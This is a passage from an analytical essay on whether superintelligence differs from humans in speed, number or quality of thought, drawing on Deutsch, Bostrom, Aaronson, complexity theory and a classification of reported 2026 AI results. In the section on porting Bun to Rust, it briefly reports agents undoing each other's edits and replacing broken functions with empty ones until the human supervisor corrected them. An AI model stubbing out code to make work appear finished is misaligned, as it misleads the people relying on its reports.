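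Deutsch was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." But if people lack something that no automation could supply, Rees is claiming that the world is not fully explicable, which Deutsch thinks amounts to believing in the supernatural.

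In *David Deutsch*, an episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch about special brain circuits of the kind Bostrom describes. Deutsch answered that such a circuit is still only a computer. He said that if someone were born without the part of the brain responsible for love or mathematical insight, engineers could in principle build a device that computed the signals the missing part would have sent, and connect it to the rest of the brain.

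Deutsch agrees with Vinge's point about dogs, at least as it applies to animals in general. He told Patel that a wolf hunting in an unfamiliar forest is running a sophisticated program from its genes, but that it cannot create explanations. He also guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rearranged its neurons in enough detail. In his view, then, apes differ from people mainly in their program, and making an ape's brain faster would not close the gap. But he denies that there is another such gap above people.

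Patel pressed Deutsch on whether an adult who cannot add up a bank deposit slip could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said yes in principle, unless the person had a brain defect. He said such people lack knowledge and a certain intellectual culture, and could acquire both if they wanted to enough, just as some of his relatives had learned new languages when they were forced to migrate.

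Deutsch and Bostrom disagree partly over words. Both accept that two minds with similar hardware can differ enormously in what they can do today. Deutsch attributes much of this difference to knowledge, and Bostrom's "quality" could include some of that knowledge. But they would still disagree about whether ordinary people could learn every idea that any possible mind could have. Yampolskiy, who thinks there are things no human can learn, would disagree with Deutsch.

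Deutsch's dilemma does not settle that question. Its second half infers "nobody can explain it" from "people cannot explain it", but a mind with different concepts might explain something that people cannot. Deutsch also needs the claim that any mind with some ability to explain has all of it. He presents a version of this claim in his book as a guess and a tentative assumption. The claim is also hard to test, because nobody can give an example of an idea that no human could think of.

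The first half depends on adding equipment to people. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that Deutsch confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs, as if all general-purpose computers were equally capable. A person with an implant that supplies mathematical insight is also no longer just a faster person. In Bostrom's terms, Deutsch is describing indirect reach, or what people could do after building something else. Bostrom grants that humans have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence if they can eventually build one. So even if Deutsch is right about what people can ultimately understand, Bostrom could still be right that a quality superintelligence would solve problems no unaided person could.

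### Whether the "super" is in the equipment

A recent essay on an online forum proposes replacing the term "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence". It notes that researchers explaining why machines will surpass people usually list faster processing, more memory, instant sharing of knowledge and self-improvement. According to the essay, these all describe the same kind of thinking with better equipment, just as a crane lifts things as people do but with more power.

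The essay argues that there is no other kind of thinking to discover. It defines intelligence as the ability to resolve conflicts and gaps when information and resources are limited, and claims that there are exactly eight ways of doing this. On this account, a system that improves itself can get better at adjusting and combining the eight but will never find a ninth, so its intelligence has a ceiling.

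Even if the list is complete, the conclusion doesn't follow. Engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone, each of which gives a 0 only when both its inputs are 1. A pocket calculator and a computer that designs proteins may both be made entirely of these gates, and they differ because of how the gates are arranged. Similarly, two minds could use the same eight operations and differ greatly in how well they combine them. The essay itself allows for better and worse "calibration" of the eight, which is a difference in how a system thinks that faster chips would not supply.

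The essay also argues that if a machine could not explain its results to a person, even with plenty of time, those results would not count as intelligent and might just be noise. But people can often check an answer without understanding how it was found. If a machine finds two large numbers that multiply to give a third, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them. The essay also claims that an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner "given sufficient time", but it does not specify how much time is sufficient, and someone who lives for eighty years cannot use an explanation that takes four hundred.

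### Possible in principle and possible at a realistic cost

The arguments from computability, from Deutsch and from equipment all rely on what people could do with enough time or hardware. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the amount matters. He leaves the difference between a ten-second and a twenty-second computation to engineers, but he thinks some differences in quantity are so large that we have to treat them as differences in quality too, such as the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

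The puzzle Lights Out shows how such differences arise. It is a grid of lamps that are also buttons. Pressing one switches that lamp and its immediate neighbours on or off, and the aim is to turn all the lamps off. The order of the presses doesn't matter, and pressing a button twice has no effect, so a solution is a set of buttons to press. With $n$ buttons there are $2^n$ possible sets.

A six-by-ten grid has 60 buttons. A computer that tries a billion lists a second would need a little over 36 years to try all $2^{60}$, and a computer 1,000 times faster would need 13 days. But on a ten-by-ten grid, the faster computer would still need about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe.

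A much better method is to write one simple equation per lamp, based on whether it needs an odd or an even number of presses among the buttons that affect it. Anyone can solve these equations by eliminating one unknown at a time, as in school algebra, in roughly $n^3$ steps.

| Size of puzzle | Trying a billion lists a second | Trying a trillion lists a second | Using the equations, at a billion steps a second |
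|---|---|---|---|
| 60 buttons | 36 years | 13 days | 0.0002 seconds |
| 70 buttons | 37,000 years | 37 years | 0.0003 seconds |
| 100 buttons | 40 trillion years | 40 billion years | 0.001 seconds |

A person who knew the method and worked by hand without a break, at one step a second, could solve the 100-button puzzle in under twelve days. In that time, the computer that tries a trillion lists a second would have tried only a tiny fraction of them.

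The thousandfold increase in speed lets the computer handle only about ten more buttons in the same time, because each extra button doubles the number of lists. In general, making an exhaustive search $v$ times faster raises the largest puzzle it can finish from $n$ buttons to

$$n + \log_2 v$$

For the method with $n^3$ steps, the same increase in speed multiplies the size of the puzzle the computer can solve by the cube root of $v$, so a computer 1,000 times faster could handle ten times as many buttons. Extra speed therefore helps a mind much more if it already has a good method.

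Solving the equations counts as efficient by the standard that defines the class P, but exhaustive search does not, because its number of steps grows exponentially. Aaronson admits that this standard can mislead. A method that takes $1.00000001^n$ steps would be faster in practice than one that takes $n^{10000}$, although such methods rarely come up.

Better methods also have limits. Many puzzles have no known shortcut like the one for Lights Out. If P is not equal to NP, as most theorists believe, some problems whose answers are quick to check have no method that is always efficient, and even a quality superintelligence could not solve every large example of them.

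### Searching for a better method

A critic can reply that a fast mind would discover the equations itself. A method is only a piece of text, so a computer could try every possible text until one worked.

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a procedure that does almost exactly this. It runs every possible program side by side, giving shorter programs more time, and checks their answers. For any problem whose answers are easy to check, it is as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor. But if the best program is $\ell$ bits long, that factor is about $2^{\ell}$. A program of 125 characters is about 1,000 bits long, so the factor would be around $10^{301}$. Aaronson remarks that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer could finish a similar search through $2^{1000}$ possible proofs.

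So any computer could in principle match the best method by blind search, but it would almost never do so in practice. People do not search blindly, though, and a human mind at 1,000 times normal speed would know some algebra and would probably think of the equations quite soon. Bostrom's case therefore requires, beyond the failure of exhaustive search, that there be useful methods that human-style thinking would take impractically long to find, however fast it ran.

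Nobody has proved that such methods exist, or that they don't. Vinge's example of a sped-up dog makes them plausible, since dogs seem unable to learn algebra at any speed. Old unsolved problems in mathematics are weaker evidence than they look, because people have spent at most a few thousand years in total on each, and a mind that does a thousand years' thinking in a day would match that in a few days. A new proof by an AI doesn't show that the AI had better ideas than people unless someone has checked how much of the work was search.

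### Smooth gains and sudden jumps

The 2014 reading group discussed whether a quality superintelligence is "just radically faster" than a human. One participant answered that speed and quality are easier to distinguish as kinds of improvement than as types of superintelligence. Continually increasing a system's speed steadily reduces the time it needs for every task, whereas continually improving its quality may suddenly reduce the time it needs for some tasks.

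The participant's example was dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is hard, so programmers often accept one that is guaranteed to be close. For a long time, the best efficient methods guaranteed only about half of the maximum. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a method that guarantees almost 88%. Anyone who needed a division within 15% of the best could then get one quickly for large networks, without a faster computer.

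Another participant was less sure that the two kinds of improvement can be told apart. Replacing a method that takes $n^2$ steps with one that takes $n \log n$ looks like a jump in speed, but if an engineer uses the new method to search through far more designs and finds a better one, the same change looks like a jump in quality. More speed can also make up for a worse method. A clinical trial with an adaptive design may need fewer patients, but a simpler trial can be just as reliable if it is larger.

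A jump in results is an unreliable sign of a better mind, because speed alone can cause one. During the First World War, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson took about six weeks to calculate a six-hour weather forecast by hand. If a team used the same method, its forecasts would go from useless to valuable as soon as it was fast enough to finish them before the weather arrived.

Comparing the gain across tasks is more informative. Doubling a processor's speed halves the time for every calculation that depends on it, large or small. Replacing a method that takes $n^2$ steps with one that takes $n \log n$ saves about two-thirds of the steps when $n$ is 10, but cuts them by a factor of about 50,000 when $n$ is a million. The new method doesn't speed up tasks that don't use it.

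Researchers can sometimes measure the contributions of faster computers and better methods separately. The mathematician Martin Grötschel examined a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute. Faster computers accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better methods for a factor of roughly 43,000. The new computers alone would have cut the time to about a month, and the new methods alone to about 17 hours.

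On that single problem, a computer 43,000 times faster would have done as well as the better methods. Speed can substitute for quality only when the gap between methods is small enough. A planner might eventually get a computer 43,000 times faster, but nobody could get one that is more than $10^{24}$ times faster, which is the gap between the two methods for the 100-button puzzle.

### Following the steps without understanding them

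Suppose someone works through a superintelligence's program by hand and gets its answer. Whether they understand the answer depends on what else they can do.

For example, if you give a friend a list of buttons to press for one board of the puzzle Lights Out, they can turn off the lamps on that board but no other. If you teach them the rules for eliminating unknowns, they can solve every board that has a solution, perhaps without knowing why the rules work. If they also understand how the equations represent the lamps, they can adapt the method to a version of the puzzle with different connections, and recognise when a calculation must have gone wrong.

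Aaronson treats much of our knowledge as procedures for answering whole families of questions in a reasonable time. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591. Both tasks concern the same fact, but people know a fast way to multiply and no equally fast way to factor.

One participant in the forum discussion of Deutsch imagined teaching Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, to a child in kindergarten. The child could learn to move the symbols correctly but would have no idea what the exercise was for. If the child forgot a rule, they could not work it out again and might not notice it was missing. The same participant thought a gradual extension of the brain could help a future self understand almost anything, but did not think the future self could then explain it all to the present one.

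The philosopher John Searle made a related argument in 1980. He imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but answers notes in Chinese by following an instruction book. Some critics replied that the person and the book together might understand Chinese even if the person alone does not. On that view, Einstein and his pencil together can understand things that Einstein alone cannot, and so can a patient clerk with a superintelligence's program.

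The clerk matches the superintelligence only with the help of the program, which contains everything that made the superintelligence clever. The clerk's correct answer is therefore no evidence that a person could have come up with it by thinking longer. This is true even for someone who only wants correct answers and doesn't care which part of the system understands them.

The size of the instruction book matters too. Aaronson considers a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to some length. It would pass any test of conversation, but it could not fit inside the observable universe. He reports the view that a program small enough to build would need ideas, learning and reasoning to match the table. He finds this view interesting but does not say whether such a program would be conscious, and a claim about its ability doesn't depend on the answer.

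### Methods, concepts and memory

With the word "quality" removed, much of the dispute comes down to a simple relation. For a task that consists only of thinking,

$$T = \frac{N}{v}$$

where $T$ is the time it takes, $N$ is the number of steps the mind needs and $v$ is the number of steps it does per second. A speed superintelligence has a larger $v$. A quality superintelligence has a smaller $N$ for many important tasks, sometimes so much smaller that no achievable speed would make up for it. Bostrom had already suggested something similar in Edge's *What Will Change Everything* (2009), where he used "qualitative" for advantages in a machine's architecture and learning algorithms. He thought these might matter more than its processing power and memory.

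Chess programs show that speed and quality can vary separately. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, examined about 80,000 positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish examined about 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and lost none, because it was much better at choosing which positions to examine. But it also did far more arithmetic on each position, using specialised chips, so it was slower when measured in positions but not when measured in arithmetic operations. Bostrom remarks in another note that speed and quality are hard to separate in AI systems that are not modelled on the brain. One reason is that a system's speed depends on what is counted as a step.

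New concepts can dramatically reduce the number of steps a computer needs, even if it runs no faster. Aaronson discusses the pigeonhole principle, by which 1,001 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. People see this at once by counting, but many standard programs try one arrangement after another, which would take an exponential number of steps. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that in resolution, a common system of logical rules, the shortest proofs of the principle grow exponentially with the number of holes. Yet Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that if resolution is also allowed to define new terms, there is a proof whose length grows only as about the fourth power of that number. His new terms describe a smaller version of the same problem, with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole, and the proof repeats this until the contradiction is obvious.

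Memory is harder to classify. Deutsch and the forum essay treat it as equipment, whereas Bostrom thinks that more of it could change how a mind understands things. People can keep only about four or five items in mind at once. Bostrom suggests that a machine with more room might grasp at a glance relationships that people have to work through bit by bit. Writing things down helps, but looking them up adds steps. Long-term memory can also limit a fast mind. Bostrom notes that a simulated human that lived through thousands of years of thinking might eventually have to forget one thing for every new thing it learned; running it faster would make it reach that point sooner.

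Whether a system needs extra memory to solve a given problem is a matter of fact, and so is the difference between $2^n$ and $n^3$ steps, though counting the extra memory as "quality" is a choice of words. But quality is not a single quantity that a system could have twice as much of. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace noted that it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by a particular factor, partly because there are several ways to improve it. One system might have excellent methods for designing drugs and ordinary ones for writing contracts, and another the reverse. To predict what either could do, a user would need to know which tasks its better methods apply to and how many steps they save.

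## Sorting the AI results of 2026 by speed, number and quality

In 2026 AI systems finished projects that would have taken people years and solved problems that people had been unable to solve for decades. These results let us apply Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence to real cases. He meant the forms for whole systems that far outperform people in nearly everything. None of these systems does, so the labels here describe only how each result came about.

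For a job that splits evenly among $n$ agents, the relation $T = N/v$ becomes

$$T = \frac{N}{n\,v}$$

where $v$ is now the speed of each agent. A result is mainly due to speed if $v$ is much larger than it would be for people, to number if $n$ is, and to quality if $N$, the number of steps, is much smaller. The people who produced these results did not sort them this way, so the labels in the table are an interpretation.

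| Case | Time and scale | Label (author's own) |
|---|---|---|
| Port of Bun to Rust | 11 days, up to about 64 agents at once | Number |
| RSA factoring records | Two records in 16 days, on idle graphics chips | Number for the factoring, speed for the programming |
| Origin of the elliptic-curve seeds | Under half an hour | Speed, tentatively |
| Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | About three hours of computing, if typical of its batch | Quality, probably |
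| Invariant subspace counterexample | Five-page paper | Quality, tentatively |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines, later 76,000 | Undecided between speed and quality |

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, but it had memory errors, many of which the language Rust catches automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun five months earlier.

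Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files. Agents then translated all 1,448 files, fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and worked through the failing tests. Typically one agent made a change, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner watched the work and changed the instructions when it went wrong, such as when agents undid each other's edits or replaced broken functions with empty ones. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The new version had 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed.

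Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or 6,000 hours at 2,000 working hours each. If 64 agents ran around the clock for 11 days, they worked almost 17,000 hours, so an agent achieved about as much in an hour as an engineer would in 21 minutes. Each agent wrote faster than a person can type, but much of the effort went into reviewing and redoing work. A single agent working at the same rate might have needed nearly two years.

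The port is therefore a case of number, although the 11-day duration makes it look like a case of speed. This classification depends on the average number of agents running. Sumner gives 64 as the peak but also writes that 64 ran for the whole 11 days. If the average was below about 23, each agent did more per hour than an engineer, so speed contributed too. The organisation of the work also mattered. The programmer Simon Willison called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering" in a blog post (2026), and Sumner did much of that engineering.

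### The RSA records

RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can recover two large prime numbers from their product. Researchers measure progress on a public list of such products, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition announced that he had factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, says that he factored an 896-bit number "with Claude" on September 19.

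Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and that the two men used otherwise idle machines. Weis's page gives the date and the two primes, but not the method, running time or amount of hardware.

The software used the general number field sieve, the best known method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers. To factor a number $M$, it needs roughly this many steps:

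$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln M)^{1/3}(\ln\ln M)^{2/3}\right)$$

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. Most of the work is a search that many machines can share, so extra chips are enough to explain the new record. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks these attacks, calls the records "faster engineering, not a math break". It estimates that a 2,048-bit number, the size in common use, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896, a difference that no realistic supply of idle machines would make up.

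The factoring itself was ordinary software running on many chips, so it counts as number. The AI's contribution was the programming, which seems to be a case of speed, since skilled programmers already knew how to move software to graphics chips. People could still measure how much faster the agents were by giving experts the same software and task. If the agents had found a method that needs far fewer steps than the formula predicts, the label would change to quality.

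### The elliptic-curve seeds

ECDSA is a widely used standard for digital signatures. It relies on curves whose equations come partly from long numbers called seeds. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected it had chosen them to hide a weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available story, which came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. He recalled making the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

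*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning this story. In under half an hour, Claude worked out that the seeds came from a standard random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) reproduces the result and credits ten people at Anthropic. Valsorda has found no good reason why the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains.

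The search needed little computing power. In Valsorda's reconstruction, the published seeds all appear within about the first 7,100 candidates from their starting times. One modern processor core would take several hours to generate 10,000 candidates for each of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Any programmer who suspected that the seeds depended on the clock could have confirmed it years ago.

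So people lacked the right guess, even though it was an ordinary one: programmers often use the clock to start random number generators. Speed seems the best label if Claude worked quickly through a list of ordinary explanations. If it went straight to the right one, that would be some evidence of better judgement, though a lucky guess could produce the same result. The employee's decision to leave out the joke sentence may also have mattered a great deal. Anthropic could check this by giving Claude the problem again with the story included, and giving the problem alone to programmers who have not heard the answer.

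### The Unique Games proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. This implies that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method for splitting a network in two can guarantee cutting more than about 88% of the maximum possible number of links, the share Goemans and Williamson achieved in 1995.

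The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), publishes the messages she sent him on the night of the release. Proofs in this area usually rely on a code, a way of writing out a solution at such length that testing a few symbols will expose most errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the two codes that specialists knew best. She also called the paper horribly written and said nobody could read it without an AI's help. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs, but apparently no person yet understood it when Aaronson wrote.

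A new construction suggests quality, and the small amount of computing strengthens the case. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each result used an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. They convert this very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens, and conclude that OpenAI did not use swarms of 10,000 agents this time, although it had before. Twenty million tokens are about 15 million words, which a person reading 250 words a minute could finish in 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Specialists had spent far longer on the conjecture. If the proof took a typical amount of computing, the AI needed fewer steps than people did, and neither speed nor number explains its success.

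This estimate has several weaknesses. The Unique Games proof may have taken much more computing than the average. The average also leaves out failures. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, so if the failures took as much computing as the successes, each success took about eleven times more than the average. That would still equal only five or six years of one person's reading. Words are also a crude measure of thought, since people do much of their thinking without them, and the model had learned a great deal of mathematics during training. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so it is hard to judge how much direction people gave.

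Quality is still the best label for this proof. Number would be the better label if OpenAI's records showed that thousands of agents had worked on the conjecture for weeks. The case for quality would also be weaker if specialists found that the strange code combined parts they already had.

### New ideas or old ones in new places

Other mathematicians' judgments of OpenAI's results complicate the label. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with a more flexible object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. He found the trick and both papers in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems he thought "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions "deeply creative".

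Here the AI applied a known idea in a new way. One explanation is that the model can draw on the techniques of every field, while a human expert knows those of only a few. A large enough group of mathematicians would also know all of them, so in principle number could substitute for this ability. In practice, the person who knows the technique has to meet the person who has the problem, and both have to notice the connection. In the equation for $T$, a model that makes the connection at once has a smaller $N$, so the result counts as quality. Someone who regards memory as a tool rather than part of intelligence would label it differently.

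Tim Santens wrote in the same collection that he had thought of one of the results, which he calls "Quasi-Riemann", as "complete science fiction". This is good evidence that specialists did not expect a proof soon. We can learn little from it about why the AI succeeded, because a fast enough search would have surprised them too.

### The invariant subspace counterexample

An operator is a rule that turns one point in a space into another, as a rotation does. Rotating a globe leaves its axis in place. The invariant subspace problem is whether every well-behaved operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must similarly map some smaller part of the space into itself. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found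 the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

A short paper is weak evidence of a short search. The model could have found the five pages almost at once or after trying a million other approaches, and we would need its records to know which. Blind search seems unlikely, however, because checking each candidate operator would take a proof. A computer can test a proposed factor of a large number by dividing, but testing an operator requires ruling out infinitely many smaller parts of the space.

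Per Enflo and Charles Read built counterexamples for other infinite-dimensional spaces in the 1970s and 1980s. If the new operator is a modest change to one of theirs, a patient human might have found it, and speed would be a better label. If it depends on an idea that specialists do not recognise, the quality label would be more secure.

### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on November 20 in four pages on his website. The formal proof, which he had produced with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. A 76,000-line version appeared five days later, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both.

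A person typing one line every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would need more than twenty years to write the first version but less than six weeks to write the second. The length of a formal proof therefore depends heavily on how someone writes it out. The first version's length makes it look like a feat of quantity, but length is a poor guide to how much thinking the discovery took.

The human contribution is harder to separate here than in the other two proofs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If Alpöge supplied the central idea and Claude carried out a long but predictable argument, this was mostly speed, but if Claude supplied an idea that Alpöge would not have had, it was quality. "Outpaced" fits either reading. To settle the matter, it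 would help to know who contributed which steps, how many copies of Claude worked on the proof, and how long they ran.

### Whether AI mostly finds counterexamples

A sceptic could accept all these proofs and still attribute most of AI's success in mathematics to search. Computers can generate many candidates quickly, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. If AI succeeded mainly by search, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results.

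djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, checked this and found no support for it. Among the 300 most discussed open problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 78 out of 372, in OpenAI's October release. The two counts probably overlap, so they are not independent confirmation.

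The figures refute the claim about counterexamples, but they don't show that AI works by insight. A program can also search for general proofs, and the invariant subspace problem shows that a counterexample may need more than search.

### Another century of human work

If people without AI would have proved the Unique Games Conjecture by 2126, the same people thinking 1,000 times faster would have proved it in about five weeks, and speed could have replaced whatever the AI had. If they would still have had no proof after ten thousand years, speed could not have replaced it. A confident choice between speed and quality therefore depends on how long people would have taken. Nobody can find that out now, because anyone who works on the conjecture knows that it is true and can look up a proof.

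Moshkovitz thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code than the AI's. Finding one would show that a more human route existed, but not that people would have found it without the AI's result. Past failures don't settle the question either. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s. An observer in 1980 could easily have concluded that it was beyond human ability.

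This problem is smaller for the Bun port. Engineers have translated large programs before, so Sumner's estimate that it would take three people a year is based on experience, and another team could test it. The RSA and elliptic-curve cases also involve tasks that people could still attempt under controlled conditions. The labels are therefore easier to defend for routine work than for the discoveries that make quality superintelligence interesting.

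AI companies could run a related experiment on their own models. OpenAI could take an older model, trained before the Unique Games proof appeared, and give it 1,000 times the computation the successful model used. If the older model found a proof, more thinking of the same kind would be enough to close the gap between the models. If it kept failing, the newer model would probably have something that extra time and copies do not supply. Leech and colleagues put the cost of a typical result at very roughly $100 to $1,000, so if the proof was typical, the experiment might cost $100,000 to $1 million. It would compare two AI models rather than an AI with people, but it would provide evidence in place of a guess about the next century.

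## Whether superintelligence lies on one scale

Calling a new AI model more intelligent than an old one assumes that the two can be ranked. Level schemes assume this of all systems, because they place Level 5 above Level 4 and superintelligence above AGI. Ranking is easy when one system is better at everything. But if one model drafts better contracts and another designs better drugs, anyone ranking them must decide how much contracts count compared with drugs, and sensible people could disagree about that.

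### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter's solution is to include every task that a computer could set and to weight the tasks by a mathematical rule. In their formula, $\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$, $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for task $\mu$, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ can expect on that task, out of a maximum of 1. A task with a 20-bit program therefore gets about a thousandth of the weight of one with a 10-bit program. The weights add up to at most 1, so every agent has a score between 0 and 1, and any two agents either tie or one scores higher.

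No computer can calculate this score, partly because there are infinitely many tasks and partly because there is no general way to find the shortest program for each one. To prove that a 50-bit program is the shortest for some task, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Programmers can find shorter programs for a task, but they can't always tell whether they have found the shortest.

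The weights also depend on the programming language. Suppose that in one language the shortest programs for a maze task and an auction task are 10 and 12 bits long, so the maze counts four times as much. If agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.3 in the auction, and agent B scores 0.5 and 0.8, A ranks higher on these two tasks. In another language the programs might be 13 and 11 bits long, so the auction would count four times as much and B would rank higher.

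Changing the language can change a weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$, even if a 100-bit program can translate between the two languages, because each bit doubles or halves the weight. Theorists often treat the choice of language as minor, since any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that for any computable agent, however poor, some choice of language gives it almost the highest possible score.

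Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may matter in practice, but they use the score only to justify placing AGI and ASI as rough marks, far apart, on a continuum. The score is adequate for this purpose because a system that does at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, scores higher under any weights. Their ASI nearly meets that condition relative to people, since it must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. It could score below people only if the few exceptions had enormous weight.

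Calling a machine superintelligent, in Bostrom's sense or DeepMind's, hardly requires a single scale, but ranking one superintelligence above another does, unless it is better at everything. Comparing today's models with the median human also requires one. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects, but limited at learning continually, handling very long documents and planning robustly. How these models rank against a person depends on how much such weaknesses count.

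Even Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, which is at the top of the continuum with the highest average score, does not earn the most in every task. A more specialised program may beat it on a particular benchmark.

### The Kardashev-style scale

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* borrows the idea of numbered levels, but replaces energy with ten "axes", each scored from 0 to 1. They are autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of predictions about the world, and economic output for the money. A weighted geometric mean combines them into one index:

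$$C = \Big(\prod_{x} x^{\,w_x}\Big)^{1/W}$$

where $x$ is the score on an axis, $w_x$ is its weight and $W$ is the sum of the weights.

Multiplying the scores gives uneven systems a lower index than averaging would. Suppose a software agent scores 0.1 on self-revision (the ability to improve its own workings without human help) and 0.9 on everything else. With the paper's default weights for software, its index is about 0.65, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary weighted average. If its self-revision score fell to 0, the index would too. Under the paper's criteria, self-revision is 0 at both of the lowest levels, so a simple office script and an AI agent that plans and uses several tools would both have an index of 0, although the agent belongs one level higher.

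The levels do not rely on the index alone. Each has separate "gates", and superintelligence, the level above "Full AGI", has six:

- The system beats teams of experts in the families of tasks tested, by a margin of, for example, two standard errors.
- Its gains per unit of resources are not shrinking in at least 80% of those families, and shrink only slightly in the rest.
- It scores at least 0.9 for coordination, for the accuracy of its predictions and, if it is a robot, for physical action.
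- It scores at least 0.9 for economic output.
- It keeps finding new tools and improving itself at a high rate.
- Its index is two fixed steps above the level that counts as full AGI.

Several of these gates concern how fast the system is improving. A machine that outdid every expert at every task but had stopped getting better would fail them, though it would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. The margin in the first gate is also a poor measure of how much better the system is, because it is counted in standard errors, which shrink as testers add tasks. Suppose a system leads the experts by an average of one percentage point, with a standard deviation of ten points across tasks. With 25 tasks, that lead is half a standard error, but with 400 tasks it is two standard errors, which is enough to pass.

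The paper also proves that an agent at level 3, which it calls "Baby AGI", will reach superintelligence in finite time under certain assumptions. One of them is that every score below its threshold rises by at least some minimum amount for each unit of resources the agent uses. Anything that rises at a minimum rate eventually passes any threshold, so the result follows largely from this assumption. It remains an open question whether real systems improve like that or level off.

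### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers who compare real models start from benchmarks, which are standard tests. A benchmark can't show which of two models is better if both score 0% or both score 100%, and models improve so quickly that each test is informative for only a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to join many tests into one long scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

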